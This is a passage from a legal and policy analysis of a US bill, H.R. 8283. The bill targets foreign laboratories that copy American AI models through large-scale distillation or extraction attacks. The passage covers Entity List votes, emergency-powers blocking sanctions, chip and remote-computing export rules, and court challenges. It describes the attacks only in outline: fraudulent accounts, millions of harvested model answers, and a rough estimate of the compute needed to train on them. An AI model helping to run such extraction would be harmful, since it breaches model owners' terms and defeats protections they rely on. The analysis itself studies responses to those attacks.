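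The clause is also less clear than the Affiliates Rule about whose holdings to add together. The rule refers to "one or more" listed owners, while the bill refers to an affiliate of "such entity", in the singular, which could mean adding up only the stakes that a single attacker holds through different companies. The better reading probably includes the stakes of several attackers, because "in the aggregate" usually has that meaning in sanctions rules and federal statutes generally treat the singular as including the plural. Officials would still have to decide this, and whether an indirect stake counts in full or is reduced at each level of ownership.

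The bill may reach further than the Affiliates Rule by covering parent companies. The rule extends only to companies that a listed entity owns. The bill does not specify who must own whom, and "affiliate" in ordinary business usage includes a parent. If a large Chinese technology group owned 80 percent of a laboratory that attacked an American model, the committee might have to vote on the whole group.

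The table compares the two tests for a foreign laboratory that is on the Entity List and that Commerce has also identified under section 4(e) of the bill, which covers monitoring new attacks.

| Ownership | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Vote under section 5(a) |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory owns 60% of a foreign subsidiary | Restrictions apply automatically | Required |
| The laboratory owns 30% of a foreign company, and another listed attacker owns 25% | Restrictions apply automatically | Required if the holdings of different attackers count together |
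| The laboratory owns 50% of a foreign holding company, which owns 50% of a foreign data-centre operator | Restrictions apply automatically to both | Required for the holding company, unclear for the operator |
| A foreign parent owns 80% of the laboratory | The parent faces no restrictions under the rule | Required if "affiliate" includes a parent |

Neither test would put a Chinese laboratory's American subsidiary on the list. Section 744.11 does not allow Commerce to list a US person, and a company incorporated in California is a US person under the export rules, even if a Chinese laboratory owns it.

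If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, the bill's clause would change little for subsidiaries, since listing an attacker would restrict them anyway. If the suspension continues, the clause would at least make the committee consider subsidiaries that might buy goods on the attacker's behalf. The committee can already list such subsidiaries by name, and the regular Entity List reviews under Supplement No. 5 include a check for affiliates that should be listed.

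### Getting off the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) amended the regulations to give companies an explicit right to request removal and to widen the grounds for listing. A company sends its reasons and evidence to the committee's chair. Commerce estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours, which seems optimistic for a company contesting allegations based on another company's private records.

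Section 744.11 allows removal if a company has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, so a former copier would have a plausible case. Convincing the committee would be harder, because removal requires a unanimous vote and any one department can block it. A department that favours removal can appeal to the higher bodies, where a majority is enough, but the company can't. The company also can't use Commerce's internal appeals procedure, because the decision on its request is final.

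The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed several entities from the list in November 2025 after reviewing additional information and concluding that they posed no significant risk. The committee also reviews the list every year without waiting for requests, according to the Bureau.

Challenging a listing in court is difficult. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack adequate evidence, but Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the export control law from this kind of review. A listed company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its legal authority, but a foreign company with little presence in the United States may have few constitutional rights.

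Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, challenged Commerce's legal authority after it was listed in 2020 over alleged forced labour, arguing that the 2018 act did not allow listings on human rights grounds. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown the obvious and extreme error that such a claim requires. A model copier might similarly argue that breaking a private company's terms of service has nothing to do with national security. It would probably lose, because advanced AI is easier to link to national security than the alleged forced labour in Xinjiang was.

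### What section 5(a) would add

Copiers are already eligible for the Entity List, although FDD Action credits the bill with making them "eligible". Section 744.11 expressly covers past involvement, so a department could already propose listing Moonshot for the copying that the White House alleged in July. The compulsory vote in H.R. 8283 would probably not cover that copying.

At present the committee considers a company only if a department proposes it, and departments may prefer not to, for example during trade talks with Beijing. Section 5(a) of the bill would require a decision by day 210 on every company that met its conditions, even if no department wanted to propose it. The members could not agree to postpone the decision, as they can with an ordinary proposal, because a statute overrides a regulation.

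The bill's opening section would also give the committee some help with the legal test. It describes extraction attacks by entities of concern as a threat to national security and foreign policy. The statement is not binding, but a department arguing for a listing could cite it as the view of Congress.

The committee could still vote against listing a company. Section 5(a) requires a determination on "whether" the companies should be on the list, and does not make an attack sufficient grounds for listing. Adding a company would take the same majority as now. A department that lost the vote could still appeal, so a dispute could continue well after the deadline.

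The bill also does not specify what would happen if the committee missed the deadline. An American model owner might ask a court to order the overdue vote. The Export Control Reform Act's exemption from ordinary court review might not cover the delay, because H.R. 8283 would be separate from that act. The owner would have to show that the delay had harmed it, and the court could order a vote but not a particular result.

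The bill does not require Commerce to publish a listing that the committee has approved. The existing regulation assigns the drafting of the entry to the Bureau of Industry and Security but sets no deadline, and Commerce has reportedly left some approved listings unpublished. Exporters do not have to follow an unpublished entry unless they have received individual letters.

Congress might not find out what had happened either. Commerce's report is due on the same day as the vote, but it only has to cover the assessment's findings. If no new entry appeared in the Federal Register, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had rejected the listing, missed the deadline, or approved a listing that Commerce was holding back.

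The bill does not require later votes. If it became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce discovered a new attacker in March 2028, the committee would consider that company only if a department proposed it. The yearly reviews might not cover the company, because they concern entities already on the list and their affiliates.

Section 5(a) would be considerably stronger with two short additions, a deadline for publishing approved listings and a new vote whenever monitoring identifies another attacker or supplier. The June text that Huizenga offered to the U.S. House of Representatives contains neither. A separate bill, H.R. 8169, would provide for "expedited consideration" of all proposals to change the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill 44 to 0 at the same meeting in April, which suggests that its members see delay as a problem well beyond model copying.

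## How do the emergency economic powers work, and what would the bill add?

An American company can usually pay a firm on the Entity List, buy its products or invest in it, because the listing restricts only the goods, software and technology the firm can receive. Blocking sanctions would stop those dealings too. The president can already impose them under the emergency powers act after declaring a national emergency. H.R. 8283 refers to that act but does not make clear whether the president would still have to declare an emergency first.

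Congress passed the act in 1977 to limit presidents' use of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which they had come to use in peacetime, even to tax imports. The House committee behind the new law expected emergencies to be "rare and brief". Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies under it by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Early orders froze the property of foreign governments, but presidents now also use the act against companies and individuals, including hackers and drug traffickers.

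### From a declared emergency to a frozen account

The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. According to an older edition of the same Congressional Research Service report, he must immediately send Congress the declaration and a report explaining why the threat qualifies and how he intends to respond. He must report again at least every six months. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which he can veto.

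An executive order then specifies whose property to freeze. President Clinton's 1995 order on Colombian drug traffickers, for example, named some people in an annex and let the Treasury add others who played a significant role in the trade, materially helped the traffickers, or were owned or controlled by them. Buretta and Lew explain in a lawyers' guide to US sanctions that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) ordinarily issues and enforces the detailed regulations.

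OFAC sanctions a company by putting it on the Specially Designated Nationals List, usually without warning, so that the company can't move its money first. Suppose OFAC designates a laboratory in Shenzhen that has $3 million in a New York bank. The bank must hold the money in a blocked account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The laboratory still owns the money but cannot withdraw it or use it to pay anyone. The act allows the government to confiscate the money only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack.

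A Chinese laboratory may have little money in the United States, so the ban on dealing with it could matter more than the freeze. US persons, wherever they are, may not pay the laboratory, supply it or buy from it. The ban can also affect foreigners' dealings. If a Brazilian customer pays the laboratory in dollars through a New York bank, the bank must stop the payment. OFAC can license particular transactions and often gives companies time to wind down contracts. The act also exempts a few things, including most informational materials.

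### The ownership rule

OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. Commerce's Affiliates Rule, which has a similar test, is suspended, but that does not affect OFAC's rule.

OFAC counts indirect stakes in the same way as the Affiliates Rule, but it considers only ownership, not control. If the Shenzhen laboratory owns 45 percent of a holding company and its founder owns the rest, designating the laboratory alone would not block the holding company, even if the laboratory controls it. If OFAC also designated the founder, the holding company would be blocked because blocked persons would own all of it.

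The rule can also cover a laboratory's subsidiary in California, which Commerce could not put on the Entity List. It does not cover a parent company, so a technology group that owned 80 percent of the laboratory could still trade unless OFAC designated it separately.

Section 5(b), the bill's blocking provision, has no ownership test of its own. But it covers "interests in property", the phrase on which OFAC bases its ownership rule, so OFAC would presumably apply that rule.

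### Penalties for breaking a freeze

The bill adopts the emergency powers act's penalties for people who break a freeze. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The Treasury raised the fixed amount to $377,700 in January 2025 to account for inflation. An American company that paid a blocked laboratory $50,000 could owe up to $377,700, and one that paid it $1 million could owe up to $2 million. The government does not have to prove that the company knew about the sanctions, although OFAC usually asks for less than the maximum if the violation was an honest mistake.

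Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The bill's penalty clause also covers attempts, conspiracies and "causing" a violation, so a foreign company could be liable if it tricked an American supplier into dealing with a blocked laboratory.

### What section 5(b) authorises

The bill would let the president "block and prohibit all transactions in all property" of the entities of concern that Commerce has identified. The property must be in the United States, enter the United States, or come into the possession or control of a US person. The last category would include money that a blocked laboratory holds at the London branch of an American bank.

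The president "may" do this. The bill sets no deadline for deciding and does not require him to explain a decision to leave a company alone. It also has no end date and no procedure for lifting the sanctions, so a blocked company would have to rely on OFAC's existing procedure.

The bill authorises only a complete freeze and does not mention milder measures, such as a ban on investing in the company or renting it computing power. The president could soften a freeze through licences, or use the emergency powers act directly to impose narrower restrictions.

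Three exceptions apply:

- **Humanitarian trade.** The freeze cannot stop sales of food, farm products, medicine or medical devices, or the payments and transport needed for humanitarian aid.
- **Government work.** Authorised US intelligence, law enforcement and national security activities can continue.
- **International obligations.** The United States can still admit foreigners when its agreement with the United Nations or another treaty requires it.

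The exception for international obligations has little effect here, because section 5(b) does not bar anyone from entering the country. The drafters probably took it from a broader sanctions law. The U.S. House of Representatives text from June repeats all three exceptions unchanged. None of them exempts ordinary imports, so a freeze could stop Americans from buying a blocked company's hardware as well as its AI services.

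### Would the president need to declare an emergency?

Section 5(b) lets the president act "pursuant to" the emergency powers act and does not mention an emergency. Congress has often made that act's powers available for sanctions outside an emergency. Casey and colleagues trace the practice to 1986, when Congress directed the president to help Haiti recover assets that its former ruler, Jean-Claude Duvalier, had allegedly stolen. In that law, Congress deemed the emergency requirement satisfied. In some later laws, including one from 2018 on Hizballah's finances, Congress wrote that the requirement "shall not apply". H.R. 8283 has no such clause.

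The closest comparison is the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which authorises sanctions for stealing American trade secrets. Like H.R. 8283, it lets the president block a foreign company's property "pursuant to" the emergency powers act and does not expressly waive that act's emergency requirement. But a separate clause in the 2022 law gives the president all the authorities in sections 203 and 205 of the emergency powers act, which contain the powers to freeze property and issue regulations, and leaves out section 202, which contains the emergency requirement. This suggests that Congress meant the president to have those powers without an emergency. H.R. 8283 has no such clause.

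If the bill became law and the president froze a laboratory's property without declaring an emergency, the laboratory could argue that acting "pursuant to" a statute means meeting its conditions. It could add that Congress waives the emergency requirement expressly when it wants to. The government could reply that section 5(b) would add almost nothing to the president's powers if it required a declaration, because he can already freeze property after declaring an emergency. The government could also point to the bill's own penalty clause, which would be unnecessary if every freeze had to come under an ordinary emergency order, because the same penalties would already apply.

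The laboratory probably has the better argument, although courts try to avoid readings that make a provision pointless. Congress sometimes passes sanctions provisions mainly to encourage a president to use powers he already has, and the drafters left out both of the usual ways to waive the requirement for an emergency. If a court agreed with the laboratory, it could set the freeze aside. The assessment, the public list and the Entity List vote would continue, because none of them depends on the emergency powers act.

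The president could avoid the dispute by declaring an emergency. In December 2014 Congress passed sanctions on Venezuelan officials without waiving the requirement to declare an emergency, and President Obama declared one the following March in the order that put the sanctions into effect. The bill's opening section would help support a declaration about model copying, although it does not call the threat "unusual and extraordinary". Relying on an older emergency would be riskier, because the 1977 act requires a new declaration for a new threat. Congress could settle the dispute by adding the roughly one-line waiver from the Hizballah law.

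### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority concluded that these words did not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

The ruling does not affect blocking sanctions, which rest on different words in the same section. Those words let the president "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The section uses the word "block" only for freezes during an investigation, but presidents have imposed full freezes since 1979, and courts have long accepted them. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's use of the act on frozen Iranian assets.

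The decision could still have a limited effect. The Court recently held a president to the act's wording in a dispute with very large economic stakes, so a president who froze a company's property under section 5(b) without declaring an emergency would now take a greater risk.

### The powers that already exist

Two sanctions programmes already cover some theft of technology. President Obama created one in 2015 with Executive Order 13694, which declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity. It lets the Treasury sanction foreigners who steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial advantage, or who knowingly use the stolen secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to the United States. The other programme, under the 2022 act, covers significant theft of trade secrets by any method.

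The government used both on 24 February 2026 against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools. According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, the broker had bought tools from Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, who was supposed to sell them only to the US and certain allied governments. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison the same day.

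The State Department first used the 2022 act to sanction Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. The law firm King & Spalding notes that OFAC sanctioned the same three, along with four others, under the cyber order at the same time. Because the cyber order already rested on an emergency, the case did not test whether the 2022 act works without one.

The table compares these powers with section 5(b).

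| | Section 5(b) of the bill | Executive Order 13694 | 2022 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Extraction attacks, and supplying accounts | Serious cyber activity, including theft of trade secrets | Significant theft of trade secrets, or knowingly benefiting from it |
| Proof of a significant threat to the US | Not required | Required | Required |
| Declared emergency | Probably required | Declared in 2015 | Probably not required |
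| Penalty for a company | Full blocking | Full blocking | At least five of twelve sanctions, which include blocking and the Entity List |
| President's choice | Free to do nothing | Free to do nothing | Must act once he names a company in his annual report, unless he waives the sanctions |
| End date | None | Lapses unless renewed each year | January 2030 |

The existing programmes are harder to apply to a company that distils Claude than to Operation Zero. The tools Williams sold were secret, but a distiller collects answers that Anthropic's own service sends out, and an answer that any customer could obtain hardly qualifies as a trade secret. A model's owner could argue that millions of answers together reveal something it has kept secret, such as how the model reasons, but no court appears to have decided this. Executive Order 13694 also covers the misappropriation of "economic resources",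 which might include a model's capabilities.

H.R. 8283 would avoid this difficulty because an extraction attack does not have to involve a secret. Commerce also would not have to show that a particular attack threatened the country.

If Congress also treated extraction attacks as trade secret theft, as IAPS recommends, the 2022 act would require the president to impose at least five sanctions on any company he named in his annual report. He could waive the sanctions if he found that doing so was in the national interest and told Congress why within 15 days. He could also avoid imposing them by leaving the company out of the report.

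### Would the bill expand the president's authority?

The Congressional Budget Office concluded in its May estimate that the bill would widen the administration's authority to regulate transactions with foreign entities and would prohibit some dealings that current law permits. American banks and companies would have to monitor more transactions and block more assets, so the office classified the bill as a mandate on the private sector.

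Others assume the government could act now. Just Security argued in May that the executive branch need not wait for the bill and should consider the designation tools it already has. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft (The Express Tribune, 2026). H.R. 8283 had not passed either chamber, so he presumably meant existing powers.

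Bessent's view of the law is probably right. A new emergency order could cover model copying directly, without proof of trade secret theft. The budget office was estimating costs for American businesses, and its document does not cover what the president could do under the 1977 act. The office also treats a freeze that the president may impose as a prohibition in the bill. Its case would be stronger if courts read section 5(b) as removing the emergency requirement, because the president would then have a power he now lacks.

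The bill would still strengthen the president's position in a lawsuit. American courts give a president the most latitude when Congress has expressly authorised his actions, and section 5(b) would specifically authorise freezes for model copying. The Treasury could also use evidence from the official assessment.

The administration has not yet used these powers against the laboratories. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the executive branch had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive new policy on distillation.

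### Khawam's proposal for a dedicated order

Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute wrote the most detailed plan for using the emergency powers act against model copying. Just Security published it in March as *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), before Huizenga introduced the bill. Khawam also wrote the outlet's later article supporting the bill. His plan is for the government to increase the pressure in three phases, giving each laboratory a chance to stop before the next phase begins.

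In the first phase, Commerce would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It would presumptively deny license applications for everything subject to the export rules, with a narrow exception for discussions about AI safety.

In the second, the president would declare an emergency over foreign misappropriation of American AI capabilities. The order would bar US cloud companies from supplying the listed laboratories with computing power for training AI, but would not yet freeze their property. The Treasury could freeze the property of executives, researchers and engineers directly involved in the copying, and of the services that supplied the fraudulent accounts. Khawam also proposes that the government consider adding the laboratories to two lists of companies with Chinese military links, one of which restricts American investment while the other affects Pentagon purchasing.

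The laboratories would face full blocking only in the third phase, if they kept copying. The Treasury could then also designate foreign cloud providers and chip smugglers that helped them. At every stage, a laboratory could reduce the pressure by making verifiable commitments to stop and dismantling its network of accounts.

Khawam favors going slowly mainly because a threat loses its value once the government carries it out. Blocking China's leading laboratories immediately could also provoke Beijing, which has already shown that it can restrict exports of critical minerals that American industry needs.

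He prefers a new order to the 2022 act because the act would largely duplicate his plan with a weaker legal basis, since it is unclear whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. He accepts that Executive Order 13694 might cover distillation, but thinks a dedicated order would send a clearer message and could include milder measures. The cyber order provides only for blocking. His argument about milder measures is less persuasive than the one about trade secrets, because presidents have amended the cyber order several times and could add such measures to it.

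Khawam's order would cover some parties that section 5(b) probably doesn't, such as an independent account seller in Singapore. The cloud ban would also have to come from the emergency powers act, since section 5(b) allows only a full freeze. The bill could supply evidence for Khawam's plan, but the president could start the plan without the bill.

### Challenging a designation

A listed company can ask OFAC to remove it by disputing the evidence or showing that it has changed. Moonshot, for example, has attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to original changes in the model's architecture, according to The Express Tribune. To refute an accusation of copying, it might have to show OFAC how it trained the model. OFAC has no deadline for deciding on a removal request.

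The company can also sue, though most challengers lose. Unlike export control decisions, OFAC's designations are open to ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but courts usually defer to the government on national security. The emergency powers act also lets officials show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

Some challengers have won, however. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington suspended an investment ban on the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon's evidence of military links was too weak. The ban came from an order under the emergency powers act, though the Pentagon had made its finding about those links under a different law. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that OFAC could not block cryptocurrency software that nobody could own or control, because it was not "property" under the act. A model copier would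 have a good chance of winning only if it found a similar flaw, such as a missing emergency declaration or a record containing little more than a rival's accusations.

A company generally needs a real connection to the United States to make constitutional arguments. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an Iranian opposition group with property in the United States had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the State Department designated it a terrorist organisation. A laboratory with an American office or bank account could cite that case, although courts often let the Treasury freeze assets first and hear objections afterwards.

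Rice (2023), in *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions*, warned that the 2022 act itself gives a sanctioned party little opportunity to object, which raises serious due process concerns unless regulations add a way to do so. H.R. 8283 has no appeals procedure either, so a laboratory that Commerce had wrongly identified might have to wait until the president froze its property before it could put its case to OFAC or a judge.

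## What would each penalty do to a company's supply of chips and cloud computing?

A Chinese AI laboratory has trouble buying Nvidia's best chips even if nobody has accused it of copying. The export rules require a licence for these chips because of where the buyer is based, and since 19 November 2026 they have also restricted large-scale renting of the chips abroad. A listing or a freeze could only take away the chips and computing power the laboratory can still get under these rules.

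### Chip licences for Chinese buyers

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. A year later, Commerce extended the requirement to Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, with a presumption of denial. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 rules also covered companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of those places.

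On 15 January 2026, Commerce published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that relaxed the policy for some chips. Under the rule, officials decide case by case on chips that fall below two limits, one on processing and one on memory speed. The export rules measure processing by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is below the limit of 21,000. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's main Blackwell chips are far above the limit.

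The seller's shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States, and the exports must not take factory capacity away from American orders. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. According to another part of the Federal Register text, the application must also list any remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Russia or six other places. Even with a licence, a sale might not go ahead, because Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips.

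For a while it was unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, because Commerce said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that had rewritten some of the relevant provisions. Commerce's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that they do, so a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent does. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) both describe the guidance.

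### What a listing would add

The January policy does not cover sales that the export rules prohibit because of the buyer's identity or its intended use of the chips. It would almost certainly not cover sales to a laboratory on the Entity List. If the committee chose the usual terms, an application to sell H200s to that laboratory would face a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review. A listing would change little for Blackwell chips, because officials already presume denial for any Chinese buyer.

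How much a listing would hurt a laboratory therefore depends on how readily Commerce would otherwise have granted licences. The laboratory would lose a valuable supply that its competitors kept if Commerce were approving most H200 applications, but very little if it were approving hardly any.

A listing would also restrict many goods that Chinese companies can normally buy without a licence, including the ordinary processors, network switches, storage and paid software that a computing cluster needs alongside AI chips. In November 2026, Commerce listed seven companies over suspected chip diversion, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. They need licences for everything subject to the export rules, with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A model copier listed on similar terms could probably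 find Chinese or other foreign substitutes for most of this equipment, though changing suppliers would take time and money. Less powerful AI chips made abroad might remain available unless the committee attached footnote 4.

A listed laboratory could also lose access to H200s that other Chinese companies own. The January rule requires a buyer to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, and the Federal Register text lists "prohibited part 744 parties" as an example of unauthorised users. Part 744 of the export rules includes the Entity List. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under a licence could disclose an unlisted laboratory as a customer and rent the chips to it, but would probably have to turn a listed one away.

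The laboratory could keep using the chips it already had, because a listing does not require anyone to return or switch off equipment. But it might struggle to get American replacement parts or unpublished software updates for them.

A listing could matter more to companies outside China and the other embargoed countries. A developer in Paris can ordinarily buy Blackwell chips without a licence. If the committee listed it for training a model on Claude's outputs in breach of Anthropic's terms, it would lose a supply that a Chinese laboratory never had.

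### Why rented computing escaped the export rules

A laboratory in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by sending its data and software to a data centre there over the internet, then downloading the trained model. Commerce concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, because the customer did not receive the equipment, and confirmed that position in 2014. It took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

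A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could not buy. Even a company on the Entity List could do this, because the list restricts exports and Commerce did not treat renting as an export. There were exceptions for the most dangerous uses. In May 2025, for example, Commerce warned that a provider might need a licence to supply computing power for training an AI model if it knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

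Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it, but the Senate had not acted when the administration issued its own rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips but not the rental of computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies "a significant volume of computing power". These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, though Russian companies already face much broader trade restrictions. Officials review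 licence applications case by case.

The threshold is a total TPP of more than 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. That is a small number of chips for a leading AI developer. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have about the same TPP as H200s. Such a cluster would have about 2.7 times the threshold TPP.

Dividing the chips between buildings may not avoid the rule, because the limit also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is less clear whether customers are counted separately or together. The Bureau's summary of the control refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and recommends that the industry comment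 on how the total is calculated. If all Chinese customers count together, ten laboratories renting 100 H200s each would put a data centre over the limit.

The supplier, not the Chinese customer, applies for the licence. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers with 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Japan, knowing that a Beijing laboratory will rent all of them, the manufacturer needs a licence before it ships them. If the data centre first rents them to a Japanese bank and switches to the Beijing laboratory two years later, the data centre's owner or operator must get the licence before the switch. Under the export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so neither company can protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. Both must also check who ultimately owns or controls the customer.

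The rule applies to covered American chips even if a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers. The usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not cover these servers, according to Morrison Foerster.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This suggests that Commerce would refuse them more chips, but it does not clearly make the continued service itself a violation. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments, so some operators may have to worry about past rentals too.

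Chips are exempt if they are for the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. The exemption helps a company such as Alibaba with its shopping business, but not with training a language model.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese laboratory.

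The licence requirement applies whether or not a company is on the Entity List. Moonshot, which is not listed, and Zhipu, which is, both come under the rule because they have their headquarters in China. But an official reviewing an application case by case would surely notice that the customer was listed, so a data centre that wanted to serve Zhipu would have a harder case to make than one that wanted to serve Moonshot.

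A smaller cluster remains outside the rule, which matters for distillation because training an existing model on copied answers takes far less computing than building the model. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, they would total 32 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that used 32 billion parameters at a time would need 6 × 32 billion × 32 billion, or about 6 × 10²¹, operations. Seven hundred H200s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed could do this in about six hours. A real project would require many experiments and repeated runs, but the computing for this stage could easily fit below the threshold.

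The rule also seems not to cover data centres in the United States. It requires licences for exports and for transfers within foreign countries, and a delivery of Nvidia chips to a data centre in Virginia is neither. A Chinese laboratory could still rent those chips if the cloud company accepted it as a customer.

### What blocking would add

If the president blocked a laboratory's property, American cloud companies would have to stop serving it, whether the chips were in Virginia or at an overseas branch. Even renting it a single chip or storing its files on an ordinary server would be unlawful without a license from OFAC.

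Suppose the laboratory had $200,000 in prepaid credit with an American cloud company. The company would have to freeze the credit, so the laboratory could not spend it on a final training run. The laboratory might also lose access to data and unfinished models in the account, at least until OFAC allowed the company to return them. OFAC could soften the effect with a wind-down period, but that would also give the laboratory time to move its work elsewhere.

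A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is usually not a US person, but most sanctions programmes forbid the American parent to approve or support dealings it could not carry out itself. A subsidiary in Singapore that relied on its parent's engineers, software and billing system would therefore find it very hard to keep serving the laboratory.

Nvidia is also a US person, so it would need OFAC's permission to sell the laboratory any chips, even those too weak to need an export licence. An export licence from Commerce would not replace that permission.

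A foreign supplier such as a Malaysian data-centre company is not a US person, so section 5(b) does not forbid it to serve a blocked laboratory. It would still risk having its dollar payments stopped or becoming liable for tricking an American supplier. An executive order like the one Khawam proposes could also let the Treasury block the company for helping the laboratory.

A foreign distributor of American-made goods might also be able to keep selling to a laboratory that was blocked but not listed. Commerce requires export licences for companies that OFAC has blocked under certain sanctions programmes, a category that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) mentions, but it would probably have to add a new programme for model copying to those programmes. Until it did, a listing would restrict the foreign distributor more directly than a freeze. The government would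 need both penalties to restrict both American services and foreign resales of American goods.

### Caution beyond the law

Suppliers often cut off a customer before the law requires it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government statement that ABC News reported. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List about 17 months later, on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

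The day after the listing, Malaysia advised data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This goes further than the Entity List, which does not forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting out floor space. The advice is still sensible, because the export rules also prohibit companies from knowingly storing or servicing illegally exported equipment, and a landlord might not know how its tenant obtained the servers. Commerce has also threatened to list foreign companies that help others evade the remote-access rule and to impose trade penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

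Investors have become cautious too. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but lenders are now reconsidering projects that depend on Chinese demand (Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The new rule may have contributed to that fall, but prices for AI chips also fall for other reasons.

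A listing or a freeze would probably make suppliers similarly cautious about dealing with a model copier. A foreign data centre that was allowed to rent the laboratory 300 H200s might decide that the income was not worth risking its own supply of chips. This effect would be hard to predict and would depend partly on whether suppliers expected the government to act against them next.

### An invented laboratory

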